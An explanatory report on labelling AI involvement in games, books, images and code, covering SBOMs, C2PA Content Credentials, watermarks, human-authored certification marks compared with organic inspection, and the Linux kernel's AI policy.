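In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published "SBOM for AI" (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), guidance that extends the ordinary SBOM to AI systems. Its seven groups of entries cover the document itself, the system as a whole, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, the security measures and the performance indicators. The entries list the parts of a product that contains AI but don't record whether AI wrote the product's code, although the guidance's name could suggest that they do.

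If *The Ferry House* used a language model to invent conversations during play, an SBOM for AI could name the model and describe its training data. The actual game contains no model, so those entries would be empty, even though an image generator made all its backgrounds. A chatbot would need a long SBOM for AI even if programmers wrote every line of its code by hand.

Other work on "AI bills of materials" mostly deals with the same subject. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes adding 36 fields to SPDX for datasets, models and their origins. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue that the AI extensions to SPDX and CycloneDX still can't show whether someone has tampered with a dataset or model, because the extensions don't cryptographically link the parts to their descriptions. They propose signing each part, including the training data, the code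 and the trained model.

### Recording AI authorship in an SBOM

Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX appears to have a field specifically for AI authorship, but a determined developer could record it in either.

SPDX comes closer. It separates a component's supplier from its originator, the party that first created it. In comments to CISA, SPDX (2025) explained that the "agent" who creates an SBOM can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, and the originator field in SPDX 3.0 accepts the same kinds of agent. The format can also describe part of a file, which it calls a snippet. An entry for one function in *The Ferry House* might include:

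```
{
  "type": "SoftwareAgent",
  "spdxId": "https://example.org/coding-assistant",
  "creationInfo": "_:info",
  "name": "Example Coding Assistant"
},
{
  "type": "software_Snippet",
  "spdxId": "https://example.org/ferry-house/tide-function",
  "creationInfo": "_:info",
  "name": "Function that calculates the tides",
  "software_snippetFromFile":
    "https://example.org/ferry-house/tides-file",
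  "software_byteRange": {
    "type": "PositiveIntegerRange",
    "beginIntegerRange": 2048,
    "endIntegerRange": 3591
  },
  "originatedBy": ["https://example.org/coding-assistant"],
  "comment": "Pasted in, then partly rewritten by hand."
}
```

The entry shows where the function is and what produced it. But the format has no standard value for how much a person changed the function, so that information has to go in the comment, where software will probably ignore it. The byte range that locates the function in the file goes out of date as soon as someone adds a line above the function.

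Developers can't list an AI assistant as an author in CycloneDX, because the standard that defines the format, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*, describes an author as a person. They could add a note to the "pedigree" section, which covers a component's history, or invent a property. CycloneDX has reserved names for properties about AI, but the main groups are for models, tokenizers (which split text into pieces for a model) and prompts.

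Adding a dedicated field for AI involvement to SPDX wouldn't be difficult. GCVE's *Best Current Practice*, a set of rules for publishing records of software vulnerabilities, already has an optional field for how much AI helped to write a record, and its values include "none". With a similar field in SPDX, stores and buyers could read AI declarations automatically, which they can't do with a comment.

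The developers would still have to fill it in, however, because their SBOM tool could find the sound library but not the tide function. A reader might reasonably assume that the two entries were equally trustworthy because they were in the same signed file, even though the entry for the tide function would be a self-declaration.

An SBOM might also omit the parts of the game that players care about most. CISA lets authors leave out files that aren't code, which would include the backgrounds and probably the Japanese text.

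### What nobody else can match

The sound library has a name, a version and a hash, and thousands of other programs may contain the same file. If the developers leave it out of the SBOM, an inspector can search the finished game for code that matches the published library.

An AI suggestion has no published original to compare it with. The developers could make up a name for the tide function and calculate its hash, but the hash would match nothing in anyone else's records and would change with their first edit. An inspector who gave the same assistant the same request might get different code.

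CISA's guidance covers a similar problem, code that a developer copies from another project. It treats the copied code as a dependency and lets the SBOM's author list it as if it were a private copy of that project. This works because the SBOM can name the project, so an inspector can compare the copy with the original, and a customer can find out later whether the original had a security flaw. A chatbot's answer usually has no such project to name, unless the model has reproduced someone's published code.

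A package manager has to keep track of the libraries a game uses because a missing library can stop the game from working. Building the game doesn't require a record of who wrote each function, and the game runs the same whether or not anyone has recorded an AI assistant's part in it.

The assistant could keep that record itself. Some coding tools already leave traces on GitHub, and an assistant could go further by logging every suggestion the developers accept and signing the log. If they published the log with the game, they could no longer plausibly deny using those suggestions. But they could also paste in code from a chatbot in a browser. The assistant's signed log would leave out that code, even though everything in the log was accurate.

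## The case for signed records attached to the file: Content Credentials

An image generator can keep a better record than a coding assistant because it produces the whole picture as a finished file. It can record how it made the picture, sign that record and attach it to the file before the developers of *The Ferry House* see the result. Supporters of Content Credentials want every camera, generator and editing program to do this, so that a picture reaches its viewers with a signed history.

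Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the standard in 2021. C2PA, the body that now runs it, argues that people can create and manipulate media so easily that viewers need a way to check its origin.

### How one picture gets its record

Suppose the developers ask their generator for a painted harbour at dusk. Under C2PA's specification, the record comes together in five steps:

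1. The generator writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. One gives the time, the name of the software and a code meaning that a trained AI model made the picture. Others can hold a thumbnail, the name of the model or even the prompt.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture file, the same kind of fingerprint that an SBOM uses for a library, and stores it as another assertion. It skips the part of the file that will hold the record, because inserting the record would otherwise change the hash.
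3. It lists the assertions in a "claim", with a hash of each one, so that nobody can later swap one assertion for another.
4. It signs the claim with a private key belonging to the company that runs it.
5. It adds a certificate, which connects the key to the company's name. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities that may issue these certificates.

C2PA calls the result a manifest, or in everyday language a Content Credential. It usually sits inside the image file. The most important assertion for an AI label, with the web address in its last line shortened, would look like this:

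```
{
  "action": "c2pa.created",
  "when": "2026-11-02T14:30:00Z",
  "softwareAgent": {
    "name": "Example Image Generator",
    "version": "3.5"
  },
  "digitalSourceType": ".../trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
}
```

A viewer's software checks the signature, looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list, and recalculates the picture's hash. If anyone has changed a single pixel, the hashes differ and the check fails. A trusted timestamp can show that the certificate was valid when the company signed, so the record can still be verified after the certificate expires.

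### What an editing program adds

One of the developers now opens the harbour in an image editor and repaints a boat by hand. This changes the picture, so the generator's hash no longer matches. The editor therefore writes a second manifest, with a new hash and its own maker's signature:

```
[
  {
    "action": "c2pa.opened",
    "parameters": {
      "ingredients": [{
        "url": "(the generator's picture)",
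        "hash": "b71e...08d3"
      }]
    }
  },
  {
    "action": "c2pa.edited",
    "when": "2026-11-03T10:01:30Z",
    "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Image Editor" },
    "digitalSourceType": ".../humanEdits"
  }
]
```

The first entry lists the generator's picture as the "parent" of the new one, and the generator's manifest stays in the file. A viewer can check only the newest manifest against the pixels, but the older one still shows what the generator's company signed.

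The editing program can also record where the change was. In one example from C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), AI removed a tree from a photograph, and the record gives the coordinates of a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high. In another, AI replaced a singer's voice between seconds 68 and 72 of a recording. A listener would learn far more from that entry than from the music industry's choice between "ai" and "AI". Some editing programs don't work in clearly defined regions, and C2PA lets them leave out the location.

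### Captured, generated or mixed

The codes at the end of each entry come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The full list appears in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for programmers from an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. These are the codes that matter most for AI:

| IPTC code | Meaning | Example |
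|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A camera or recorder captured it from real life | A photograph of a ferry |
| digitalCreation | A person made it with non-generative tools | A map drawn in a paint program |
| humanEdits | A person altered it with non-generative tools | The repainted boat |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A trained AI model made it | The generated harbour |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | AI material combined with other media | The photograph with the tree removed |
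| compositeSynthetic | Several elements, at least one of them synthetic | A drawn ferry on a generated sea |
| composite | Several elements, which may or may not include AI | A collage from mixed sources |

The codes distinguish kinds of AI involvement but not amounts. A portrait from which AI removed one speck of dust and a street scene to which AI added a crowd would both carry the code "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia".

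In 2024 Meta began to put a "Made with AI" label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts if such codes in the file's metadata indicated AI use. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs that they had only retouched. The metadata was true, because an AI tool had altered part of the picture, but many people would take "Made with AI" to mean that the whole scene was artificial. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July, and in September it moved the label on pictures that AI had only edited into a menu.

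Few people tap such a label to learn more. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Facebook users saw the "AI info" label on more than 360 million posts, reels and stories in 29 days of October 2024. They interacted with it on nearly 6 million items, less than 2% of that number. An accurate explanation one tap away therefore does little to correct a label with misleading wording.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, describes how an attacker could exploit this by putting a genuine photograph into an AI editor and making a trivial change. The editor signs an accurate record of the change. If a website then shows only that the picture involves AI, the attacker can dismiss real evidence as fake. The report recommends showing viewers the edited region and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original.

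### What a valid signature proves

As with a signed SBOM, a valid signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file or the record since, but it doesn't prove that the assertions are true. A manifest with a valid signature could still attribute the generated harbour to a camera.

C2PA nevertheless tells consumers that they can trust the data "was captured correctly", because a trusted product signed it. How far this trust is justified depends on where the signing happens. If a generator runs on a company's own servers, its users can't tamper with the program or the signing key. Young and colleagues are willing to vouch for the accuracy of records that Microsoft creates and signs on its own servers.

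They are much more cautious about software on a personal computer. The computer's owner can usually modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest, and may be able to make another program use the signing key. Phones protect both the manifest program and the key better. A conventional camera that works offline can't support high confidence unless its maker builds secure hardware into it. In 2025 a camera maker had to revoke its signing certificates because of a security flaw.

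C2PA now tests products before admitting them to its list, and its certificates can indicate how secure a product is, much as SLSA's levels rank signed build records. But when Microsoft published its report in January 2026, websites had no guidance on how to explain these levels to viewers. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

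Honest records can also have gaps. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that someone may modify a file without updating its history. If a developer copies an AI-generated seagull from her browser and pastes it into the harbour, the image editor receives only pixels. It may well sign a record that includes her brushwork but omits the seagull. A coding assistant's log has the same gap when a programmer pastes in code from elsewhere.

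### Statements that people add

The standard is meant to separate information a program generates itself from information it receives from elsewhere. The program's own entries, such as "opened" and "edited", are called "created" assertions, and the signer takes responsibility for them. "Gathered" assertions come from other sources, and include the camera model in a photograph's older metadata and anything a person has typed in. The signer includes these in the record without vouching for them.

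If a developer types "I painted the ferry by hand" into her image editor, the note should therefore be a gathered assertion. The Content Authenticity Initiative's toolkit treats every assertion except the hash as gathered unless the programmer changes a setting. This default is sensible because a programmer who forgets the setting will make the company vouch for too little, while one who changes it carelessly could make the company vouch for the developer's claim.

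Some of the most useful facts about AI use can only come from people. A translation service could put "prompt_guided" in C2PA's entry for human oversight when it translated the script of *The Ferry House*. It would have no record of who checked the translation afterwards, so the developers would have to add that themselves.

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has designed a way for people to sign such statements. Its *Identity Assertion* lets a named person or organisation sign a chosen list of assertions, separately from the tool's signature. Scott Perry, one of the group's chairs, told the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on standards for digital identity, that this brings "human claims to digital media".

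Most artists don't have the kind of certificate that a large company uses, so CAWG allows a trusted third party to check an artist's website or social media accounts and issue a credential that connects the artist to the work. A viewer could then confirm that the developer of *The Ferry House* claimed to have painted the ferry. Nobody would have checked whether she painted it, so her signed statement would still be a self-declaration that rests on her word as much as an answer on itch.io's form does. But if a buyer later found that she had lied, the credential would identify her as the person who made the claim, and she couldn't easily deny it.

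### What happens when someone uploads the file

Viewers benefit from a signed record only if it reaches them. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials. They posted it on eight platforms with the default settings, and every platform removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to see.

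The newspaper tested only one video, but Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test over three weeks that autumn. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

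In March 2026 Indicator published a second test, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Share of AI items labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Indicator made the items, so it knew that each one should have had a label, and the percentages directly measure coverage. They probably overstate coverage across the system as a whole, because Indicator used only tools from three large companies that have promised to mark their output, and many open-source models add no mark.

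Some of the failures began with the generator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item from OpenAI's tools correctly, according to the IPTC. Meta apparently wasn't adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has also expressed concern about reports that Meta applies the standard inconsistently to its own tools' output. The system can therefore work, but only if the generator writes the record and the platform reads it.

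Young and colleagues posted a picture with Content Credentials, a signed record of its origin, on several platforms in February 2026. LinkedIn displayed the credentials automatically, but the team's screenshots from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube show an AI label that the uploader had chosen to add.

California's 2027 rule will also require large platforms to preserve such records where technically feasible. That should reduce the number of records lost on upload, but users can still post a screenshot of the picture, which has none of the original's history. Content Credentials are therefore much more useful for proving where a picture came from than for catching someone who hides it.

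### Watermarks as a fallback

An invisible watermark is a pattern that software hides in the picture or sound itself. A generator might make tiny changes to the colours of the harbour that no player would notice but a detector could find. The pattern can survive a screenshot or a change of file format. It can hold very little information, so it often contains only a reference number, which a checker can use to look up the full manifest in a database. The EU's code therefore pairs watermarks with metadata.

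Young and colleagues worked out what a checker might find if a company used signed manifests, watermarks and a database of picture fingerprints together. They listed 60 combinations of results and considered 20 reliable enough to show the public. In 16 of the 20, the manifest is still attached and its hash matches the file. In the other four, the manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. The combinations aren't equally common, so these counts don't show what share of files would pass. For now, most files have no such record.

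All 20 reliable results require a matching hash. If a platform compresses the harbour picture, its hash changes. The watermark may still lead back to the generator's record, but the checker can't tell whether someone has also altered the picture in a way that matters. Young and colleagues would keep that result from the general public and offer it to forensic investigators. So the watermark is a weaker fallback on social media, where platforms routinely compress uploads.

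Watermark detectors also make mistakes, and attackers can remove or forge the patterns. Young and colleagues cite a competition entry that removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the images. Outsiders often can't check for a watermark, because companies keep some detectors private to stop attackers from studying them. When Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies in August 2026, it found them for six and fooled all but one of those detectors. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) concludes that every technique for identifying AI content has important technical limits, and that policy has to allow for them.

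### Text, code and finished games

Content Credentials work best for images, audio and video. They can also go into a PDF or an Office document, and C2PA shows how to mark paragraphs 3 to 5 of a section as AI-generated. But if someone copies those paragraphs into an email, the document's metadata isn't copied with them.

C2PA's specification also defines a method for plain text that stores the manifest as invisible characters. If someone copies only part of the text or changes a word, the hash no longer matches, and retyping the text removes the record. Text watermarks, which depend on subtle patterns in word choice, can disappear if someone paraphrases the text.

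Source code has the same weakness. Even if a chatbot signed the function that calculates the tides, the signature would be useless as soon as the developers fixed a bug in the function.

Even the game's pictures could lose their records before release. Starling Lab used C2PA to put its prototype label into three-dimensional scenes, and the label disappeared when a scene was exported as a video. Game engines commonly convert artwork into their own formats, so players who bought *The Ferry House* might receive the harbour pictures without their credentials. The developers could keep the generator's original files and show them to anyone who asked. Those files would confirm that AI made the backgrounds, which the developers have already declared. They would have no signed record for the English script, which its author wrote in an ordinary text editor.

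## The case for certifying human-made work instead

The writer of the English script for *The Ferry House* used no AI for it, but players who see the AI disclosure on the game's store page may assume that she did. Supporters of human-made marks would label her script and leave the AI-generated backgrounds unlabelled. They argue that makers who used AI may lose sales by admitting it, whereas makers who used none want buyers to know and will go to some trouble to prove it. Alan Finkel, a former chief scientist of Australia who co-founded the certifier ProudlyHuman, told the Reuters Institute, "Instead of trying to force the disclosure of AI, let's celebrate human authorship".

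Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* compares marks for human-made work to French wine origin labels and Fairtrade labels, which sellers display because they add prestige. The organic seal is probably the most instructive precedent, since it too certifies a production method.

The Authors Guild, the US writers' association that owns the best-known human-made mark for books, would rather see labels on AI-generated books and has lobbied for a law requiring them since 2023. It created its mark because members wanted something in the meantime. According to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork*, the law professor Jacob Noti-Victor suggests public certification alongside using consumer and copyright law against hidden AI authorship.

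### Marks that rest on the maker's word

The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored mark for members in January 2025 and later opened it to anyone with a book published in the United States. Its *Human Authored FAQ* requires people to have written all but a trivial amount of the text. Authors may use AI to correct spelling and grammar, compile an index or think of a title, but not to rewrite whole sentences. Outlining with AI is acceptable only "at a very high level", and using it to develop characters or plot is against the spirit of the mark. What seems to be an earlier edition of the FAQ allowed any AI outlining that left no AI text in the book, so two books with the same mark may have met different rules.

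To register a book with the Guild, an author proves her identity, signs a licence agreement promising that the book qualifies, and receives a number that readers can look up in a public database. The Guild does not check the manuscript. Registration is free for members and costs others $10 a title. An author who registers a book that she knows contains AI text breaks the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may also be committing consumer fraud.

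If the writer of *The Ferry House* turned her script into a novella, she could register the English text. The Spanish and Japanese versions would need separate certifications, and would fail because a machine translated them. She also could not print the mark on a cover that used one of the generated harbours.

By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles as human-authored through the Authors Guild, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). A Marketplace report, quoted by Currier on a copyright blog, said the Guild had 15,000 members shortly before the launch. If nearly all of the 3,000 were members, about one member in five had used the mark in its first 14 months.

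In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Friedman calls certification without independent verification "not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about legitimate authors who aren't entirely honest about their AI use. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that most authors are honest and fear being sued, and that much of the economy depends on enforceable promises. The Guild also points out that publishers rely on a similar promise when an author warrants that a book is her own work. But undisclosed AI text is harder to detect than plagiarism because there is usually no original for readers to find.

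The Guild would also struggle to pay for many lawsuits. Rasenberger says any lawsuit costs at least six figures. Even if the Guild spent its $10 fees on nothing else, it would need fees from 10,000 titles to fund one $100,000 case, and authors had certified half that many by March. The Guild also plans to send warning letters and ask retailers to remove books, which is much cheaper.

Britain's Society of Authors runs a Human Authored scheme with the Guild. Authors sign a declaration, and readers can search a database of the books. *AI and Copyright*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, lists brainstorming among the permitted uses but does not include the Guild's restriction to "a very high level". The logo is free to the society's members, according to AI Productivity's *UK Authors Launch 'Human Authored' Logo*.

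Not By AI requires even less. Its founder told Website Planet that anyone who estimates that people created at least 90% of their content may display its badges. That 90% can include work inspired by AI. *Sought by AI*, a critical blog post, calls the figure arbitrary, and makers could reach different answers depending on whether they count words or hours. The badge's promoters claim a community of more than 200,000 pages and creators, a figure repeated in ToolMage's *Not By AI*. That would make the badge far more widespread than the Guild's mark, but a single website could account for many of those pages.

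Displaying such a badge falsely may break advertising law, but someone has to notice before the law can be enforced. The site human-made.it, which offers similar free badges, has a form for reporting suspected AI use. The founder of an earlier scheme for authors said in Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023) that it would respond to such reports by asking for proof of copyright and investigating further. Proof of copyright may show who owns a book, but it is little evidence of how the book was written.

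### Marks that ask for evidence

Books By People, a British company that wants to create a market for "organic literature", certifies books through their publishers. It began in 2025 by reviewing each publisher's editorial practices and a sample of its titles. It now reviews individual titles, using accounts of how the author created the book, the manuscript's history and what it calls "signature analysis". Its co-founder Esme Dennys said that it had rejected detection software as too easy to deceive and too prone to mistakes, according to Publishers Weekly's *Frankfurt Book Fair 2025* (2025). AI may help with spelling or formatting but may not generate or rewrite "meaningful content", according to the definition quoted by Rare Book Monthly.

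Four small presses had joined Books By People at the launch. Geek Native's *Can an Organic Literature stamp save human authors from the AI flood* reports that the first certified book, the novel *Telenovela*, came from Galley Beggar Press, whose co-director Sam Jordison advises Books By People. NIPC Branding's *Certification Marks* explains that UK law forbids the owner of a certification mark to supply the kind of goods it certifies, so Books By People can't certify books of its own. It can still take fees and advice from the publishers whose books it judges.

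The company says on its website that the UK Intellectual Property Office has approved the regulations for its mark. In July 2026 the office had accepted them only provisionally, and others could still oppose the mark, according to the office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026). Approval of the rules for using the mark wouldn't establish how often the review catches AI writing. The company's home page mentions no penalty for a false claim.

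An applicant to ProudlyHuman verifies an email address and phone number, pays, and declares that any AI use was minimal. Several detection programs then examine the text, and a person reviews unclear cases. ProudlyHuman tells rejected applicants only that it "could not confirm" that a person wrote the work, and they can appeal. It also compares the published version with the one it examined, which stops an author from certifying one text and selling another. The No AI Movement offers both a free declaration and a paid, audited certificate.

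A certifier that relies on an AI detector repeats the detector's errors. *We needed a way to take AI use away from accusation* (Bartz, 2026) recounts a test of Verify My Writing, which sells certificates based on detection scores. Another writer, Ron Charles, gave ChatGPT the transcript of an interview he had done and told it to write a 500-word story in his voice. He paid Verify My Writing $10 and received a certificate for "100% Human Based" text; the whole process took 90 seconds.

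### What an organic inspector checks

US organic farmers need more than a signed promise to obtain the organic seal. eCFR's *General requirements for certification*, part of the federal regulations, requires them to give a USDA-accredited certifier a plan of how they farm and to update it every year. They must keep records for at least five years. An inspector visits every certified business at least once a year, and each certifier must also make unannounced visits to at least 5% of the businesses it certifies.

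The inspector has to check that the quantities add up, which the rules call a mass balance. Suppose a farm harvested 300 tonnes of organic maize and bought none. If its invoices show that it sold 800 tonnes as organic, its records show no organic source for the other 500. The inspector also traces products through the paperwork to the previous certified business in the chain. Certifiers may test soil, water, plants or finished food for prohibited substances, but the rules let them decide when.

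Farmers pay the certifiers that inspect them, and certifiers compete for their business. Laufer, who wrote a book about organic food, told MPR News' *Can you trust that organic label on imported food?* (2014) that a strict certifier could therefore lose customers to a lenient one. He was convinced that fraud was common, though MPR News noted that his book uncovered little evidence of it. Organic regulations limit shopping around for a lenient certifier by making applicants name any certifier they have approached before and hand over its findings of non-compliance. The human-made marks have the same conflict of interest, and an author whom ProudlyHuman turned down could try Verify My Writing.

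### A fraud behind genuine certificates

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain broker, had certified organic fields. From 2010 to 2017 he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, over 90% of it falsely marketed as organic. *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, puts the sales at more than $142 million. Constant told customers that the grain came from his certified land, but he had bought some of it from other growers, grown some on certified fields sprayed with unauthorised chemicals, and mixed organic grain with non-organic grain.

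In 2016 Constant's sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic maize grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans. Most of the grain became animal feed, so shoppers paid extra for "organic" meat from animals that had eaten it. A judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison in 2019. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received between three and 24 months.

Organic grain looks the same as ordinary grain but can sell for two or three times the price, as Pfankuch reported for South Dakota News Watch. The certificates on Constant's fields were genuine, but customers couldn't tell from them which fields a particular load had come from. Certifying human-made novels would have a similar weakness if the certifier approved an author or her publisher without checking each book, because she could write her first book herself and generate the next one with AI.

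The USDA tightened its rules in 2023 and gave businesses until March 2024 to comply. USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) cites Constant's case and argues that the new checks would have helped to stop such a fraud earlier. The main changes were:

- Mass-balance and traceability checks became part of every annual inspection, and the 5% minimum for unannounced visits took effect.
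- Many brokers, traders and importers now need certification. In a separate $71 million case, the people responsible had set up new brokerages, which needed no certificate, after the USDA revoked their organic certification.
- Every organic shipment entering the country needs an import certificate.
- Certifiers must issue certificates from a central database, and their inspectors must meet minimum standards of training and experience.

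A USDA official said in early 2025 that up to 95% of import certificates were now valid, according to Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025). That is evidence of better paperwork, but a valid certificate doesn't prove that the goods are organic, since Constant's customers also thought they were buying from a certified farm.

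### Auditing a novel

A certifier could adapt most of the organic checks to a novel, but each would be easier to defeat:

| Organic check | Nearest equivalent for a novel | How a dishonest author could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Farming plan | The author's account of her methods and tools | Leave out the chatbot |
| Mass balance | A version history that shows the text growing over months | Retype the chatbot's text at a natural pace |
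| Tracing to the supplier | Dated drafts that an editor or agent received along the way | Generate rough drafts and send those |
| Residue test | An AI detector | Find a style that the detector misses |
| Unannounced visit | An interview about scenes she cut or changed | Study the drafts beforehand |

The mass balance is the check that works least well for writing. A field can grow only so much maize, so a farm that sells more must have another source. A novel's length doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Only the speed of writing might reveal cheating. The Guild's limit of ten new titles a year without special permission is a crude check of this kind, since few people could write more.

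Cheats can also fake a version history without typing anything. Derek Newton, who founded Verify My Writing, told Bartz that dozens of "autotypers" can feed text into a document at a set rate, including mistakes and corrections. He thinks a system that already has a record of how a particular person types would be much harder to fool. But that person would have to do all their writing in a program that monitored them. Fakewhale's *The Fetish of Provenance* describes artists who already keep screenshots and software logs to satisfy galleries, and argues that keeping these records changes how they work.

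Fakewhale also objects that such a label certifies an absence, which nobody can observe directly. Organic certifiers similarly have to verify that a farmer has not used prohibited substances. They do this partly by documenting what the farmer did, from buying seed to selling the crop. A novelist's notes, abandoned chapters and letters from her editor could likewise make human authorship more likely, without proving that she never used a chatbot. Forging all of them would take far more work than signing a false declaration, and she would have to deceive an editor who watched the book develop or persuade the editor to take part.

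Honest authors could fail such an audit too. Someone who drafts in longhand, deletes old files or began the book ten years ago may have little evidence to show. Authors also may not know whether AI was used on their work. One commenter on Friedman's article asked how an author could tell whether an editor had used it on an early draft.

### What an audit would cost

Suppose an auditor spent ten hours on a novel, reading samples of the drafts, checking the version history, interviewing the author and writing a report. At an assumed $50 an hour, the audit would cost $500. For three invented levels of earnings, the author would pay:

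| Author's earnings from the book | $10 declaration | $500 audit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The 2023 organic rule costs businesses an estimated $14 million to $19 million a year, about 0.03% or less of US organic sales in 2021. That excludes inspections that farmers already paid for, but spreading checks over a large industry helps keep the cost small relative to sales. A first-time novelist would have to pay for a full audit out of the earnings from one book, and could easily decide that a human-made mark wasn't worth it. Readers who relied on the mark then couldn't tell her book from an AI-generated one.

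A certifier could base its fees on income, as Books By People does with its publishers' turnover. It could also audit a sample. Organic rules already let small farmers apply as a group that inspects its own members every year. The outside certifier then inspects every member it considers high-risk, and at least 1.4 times the square root of the number of members or 2% of them, whichever is greater.

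For the Guild's 3,000 certified authors, the formula gives 77 outside audits. At $500 each, they would cost $38,500, or $7.70 for each of the 5,000 certified titles, which is less than the fee non-members already pay. Copying the yearly internal inspections as well would cost more. Without those inspections, an author who lied would have about a 1 in 39 chance of being audited, unless something about her books made the certifier suspicious.

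## The case against labelling AI involvement

Opponents of AI labels don't think makers should have to declare their use of AI or be audited for it. Some think AI is becoming an ordinary tool, so nearly every product would carry the label and buyers would learn nothing from it. Others care more about who is responsible for a work than which tools were used to make it, or object that a labelling rule nobody can enforce burdens only honest people. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, made all three arguments in 2026 and dropped their own AI label that October.

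### When nearly every game involves AI

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, whose store competes with Valve's Steam, has called Valve's disclosure rule "really irresponsible" and unfair to developers, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam’s required AI disclosure is the right move*. In a November 2025 post on X, he accepted that AI tags make sense for art exhibitions, where authorship matters, and for marketplaces that license content, where buyers need to know what rights they are getting. He said they made no sense for game stores, because AI would be involved in nearly all future games.

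Information theory can show how much a label loses as AI use spreads. If a share p of games use AI and every developer answers truthfully, a yes-or-no label gives a buyer this many bits of information on average:

```
H(p) = -p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p)
```

One bit is what you learn from seeing how a fair coin landed.

| Share of games that use AI | Average information from the label |
|---|---|
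| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

About half of Steam's new releases in October 2026 carried a disclosure. If those disclosures were complete, a yes-or-no label would now be about as informative as it can be, so Sweeney's argument applies to a future market. It also applies only to yes-or-no labels. Even if every game used AI, players could still learn from Steam's written statements whether a model had drawn one promotional banner or written the whole script.

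GamesRadar+ interviewed nearly three dozen developers about generative AI, and several of them defended store disclosures. Brian "Burgee", who makes *Erenshor*, said that players have a right to know how games are made and to choose what they support. Brandon Sheffield of Necrosoft Games wants every platform to copy Steam's rule, although he thinks many developers don't disclose their AI use. Helen Carmichael of Grey Alien Games also favours transparency, but pointed out that casual games already use generative AI widely. Their answer to Sweeney is that some players want the information, whether or not most games would carry the same disclosure.

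### The Linux kernel's tag

Programmers propose changes to the Linux kernel by emailing patches to the maintainers of the relevant code. In July 2025, Gilbert (2025) proposed that contributors name any automated tool that had generated a substantial part of a patch. People worried about copyright could then track AI code, and maintainers could find a tool's other patches if it turned out to miss a certain kind of error. Another developer, Steven Rostedt, replied that he had once received a patch without knowing that AI had written all of it. He said that if he had known, he would have examined it more thoroughly and found a very minor mistake.

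Sasha Levin, also a kernel developer, doubted that anyone could say which tools should count. A code checker may suggest a one-line fix or apply it, and autocompletion may finish a variable's name or write an entire function. Rostedt suggested treating AI like another developer and crediting it whenever a person would deserve credit for the same help.

Torvalds didn't want the rules to treat AI as special. "It's just another tool, guys," he wrote that November, quoted in Brown's (2027) *Zack's Kernel News*. He conceded that AI could make the results much more subtle, but didn't think the problem was new. In January 2026 another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, objected that this attitude assumed the kernel was immune to AI slop, meaning careless machine-written patches. Torvalds (2026) replied on the kernel mailing list that "the AI slop people aren't going to document their patches as such".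 He thought documentation was for "good actors" and could never solve the slop problem.

The Linux kernel's policy on AI-generated code came out with version 7.0 in spring 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Every kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The policy forbids AI agents from adding this line. A person must review all AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing requirements, sign it off and take full responsibility for it.

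Contributors who had used AI also had to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the name of the model, followed by any specialised analysis tools:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

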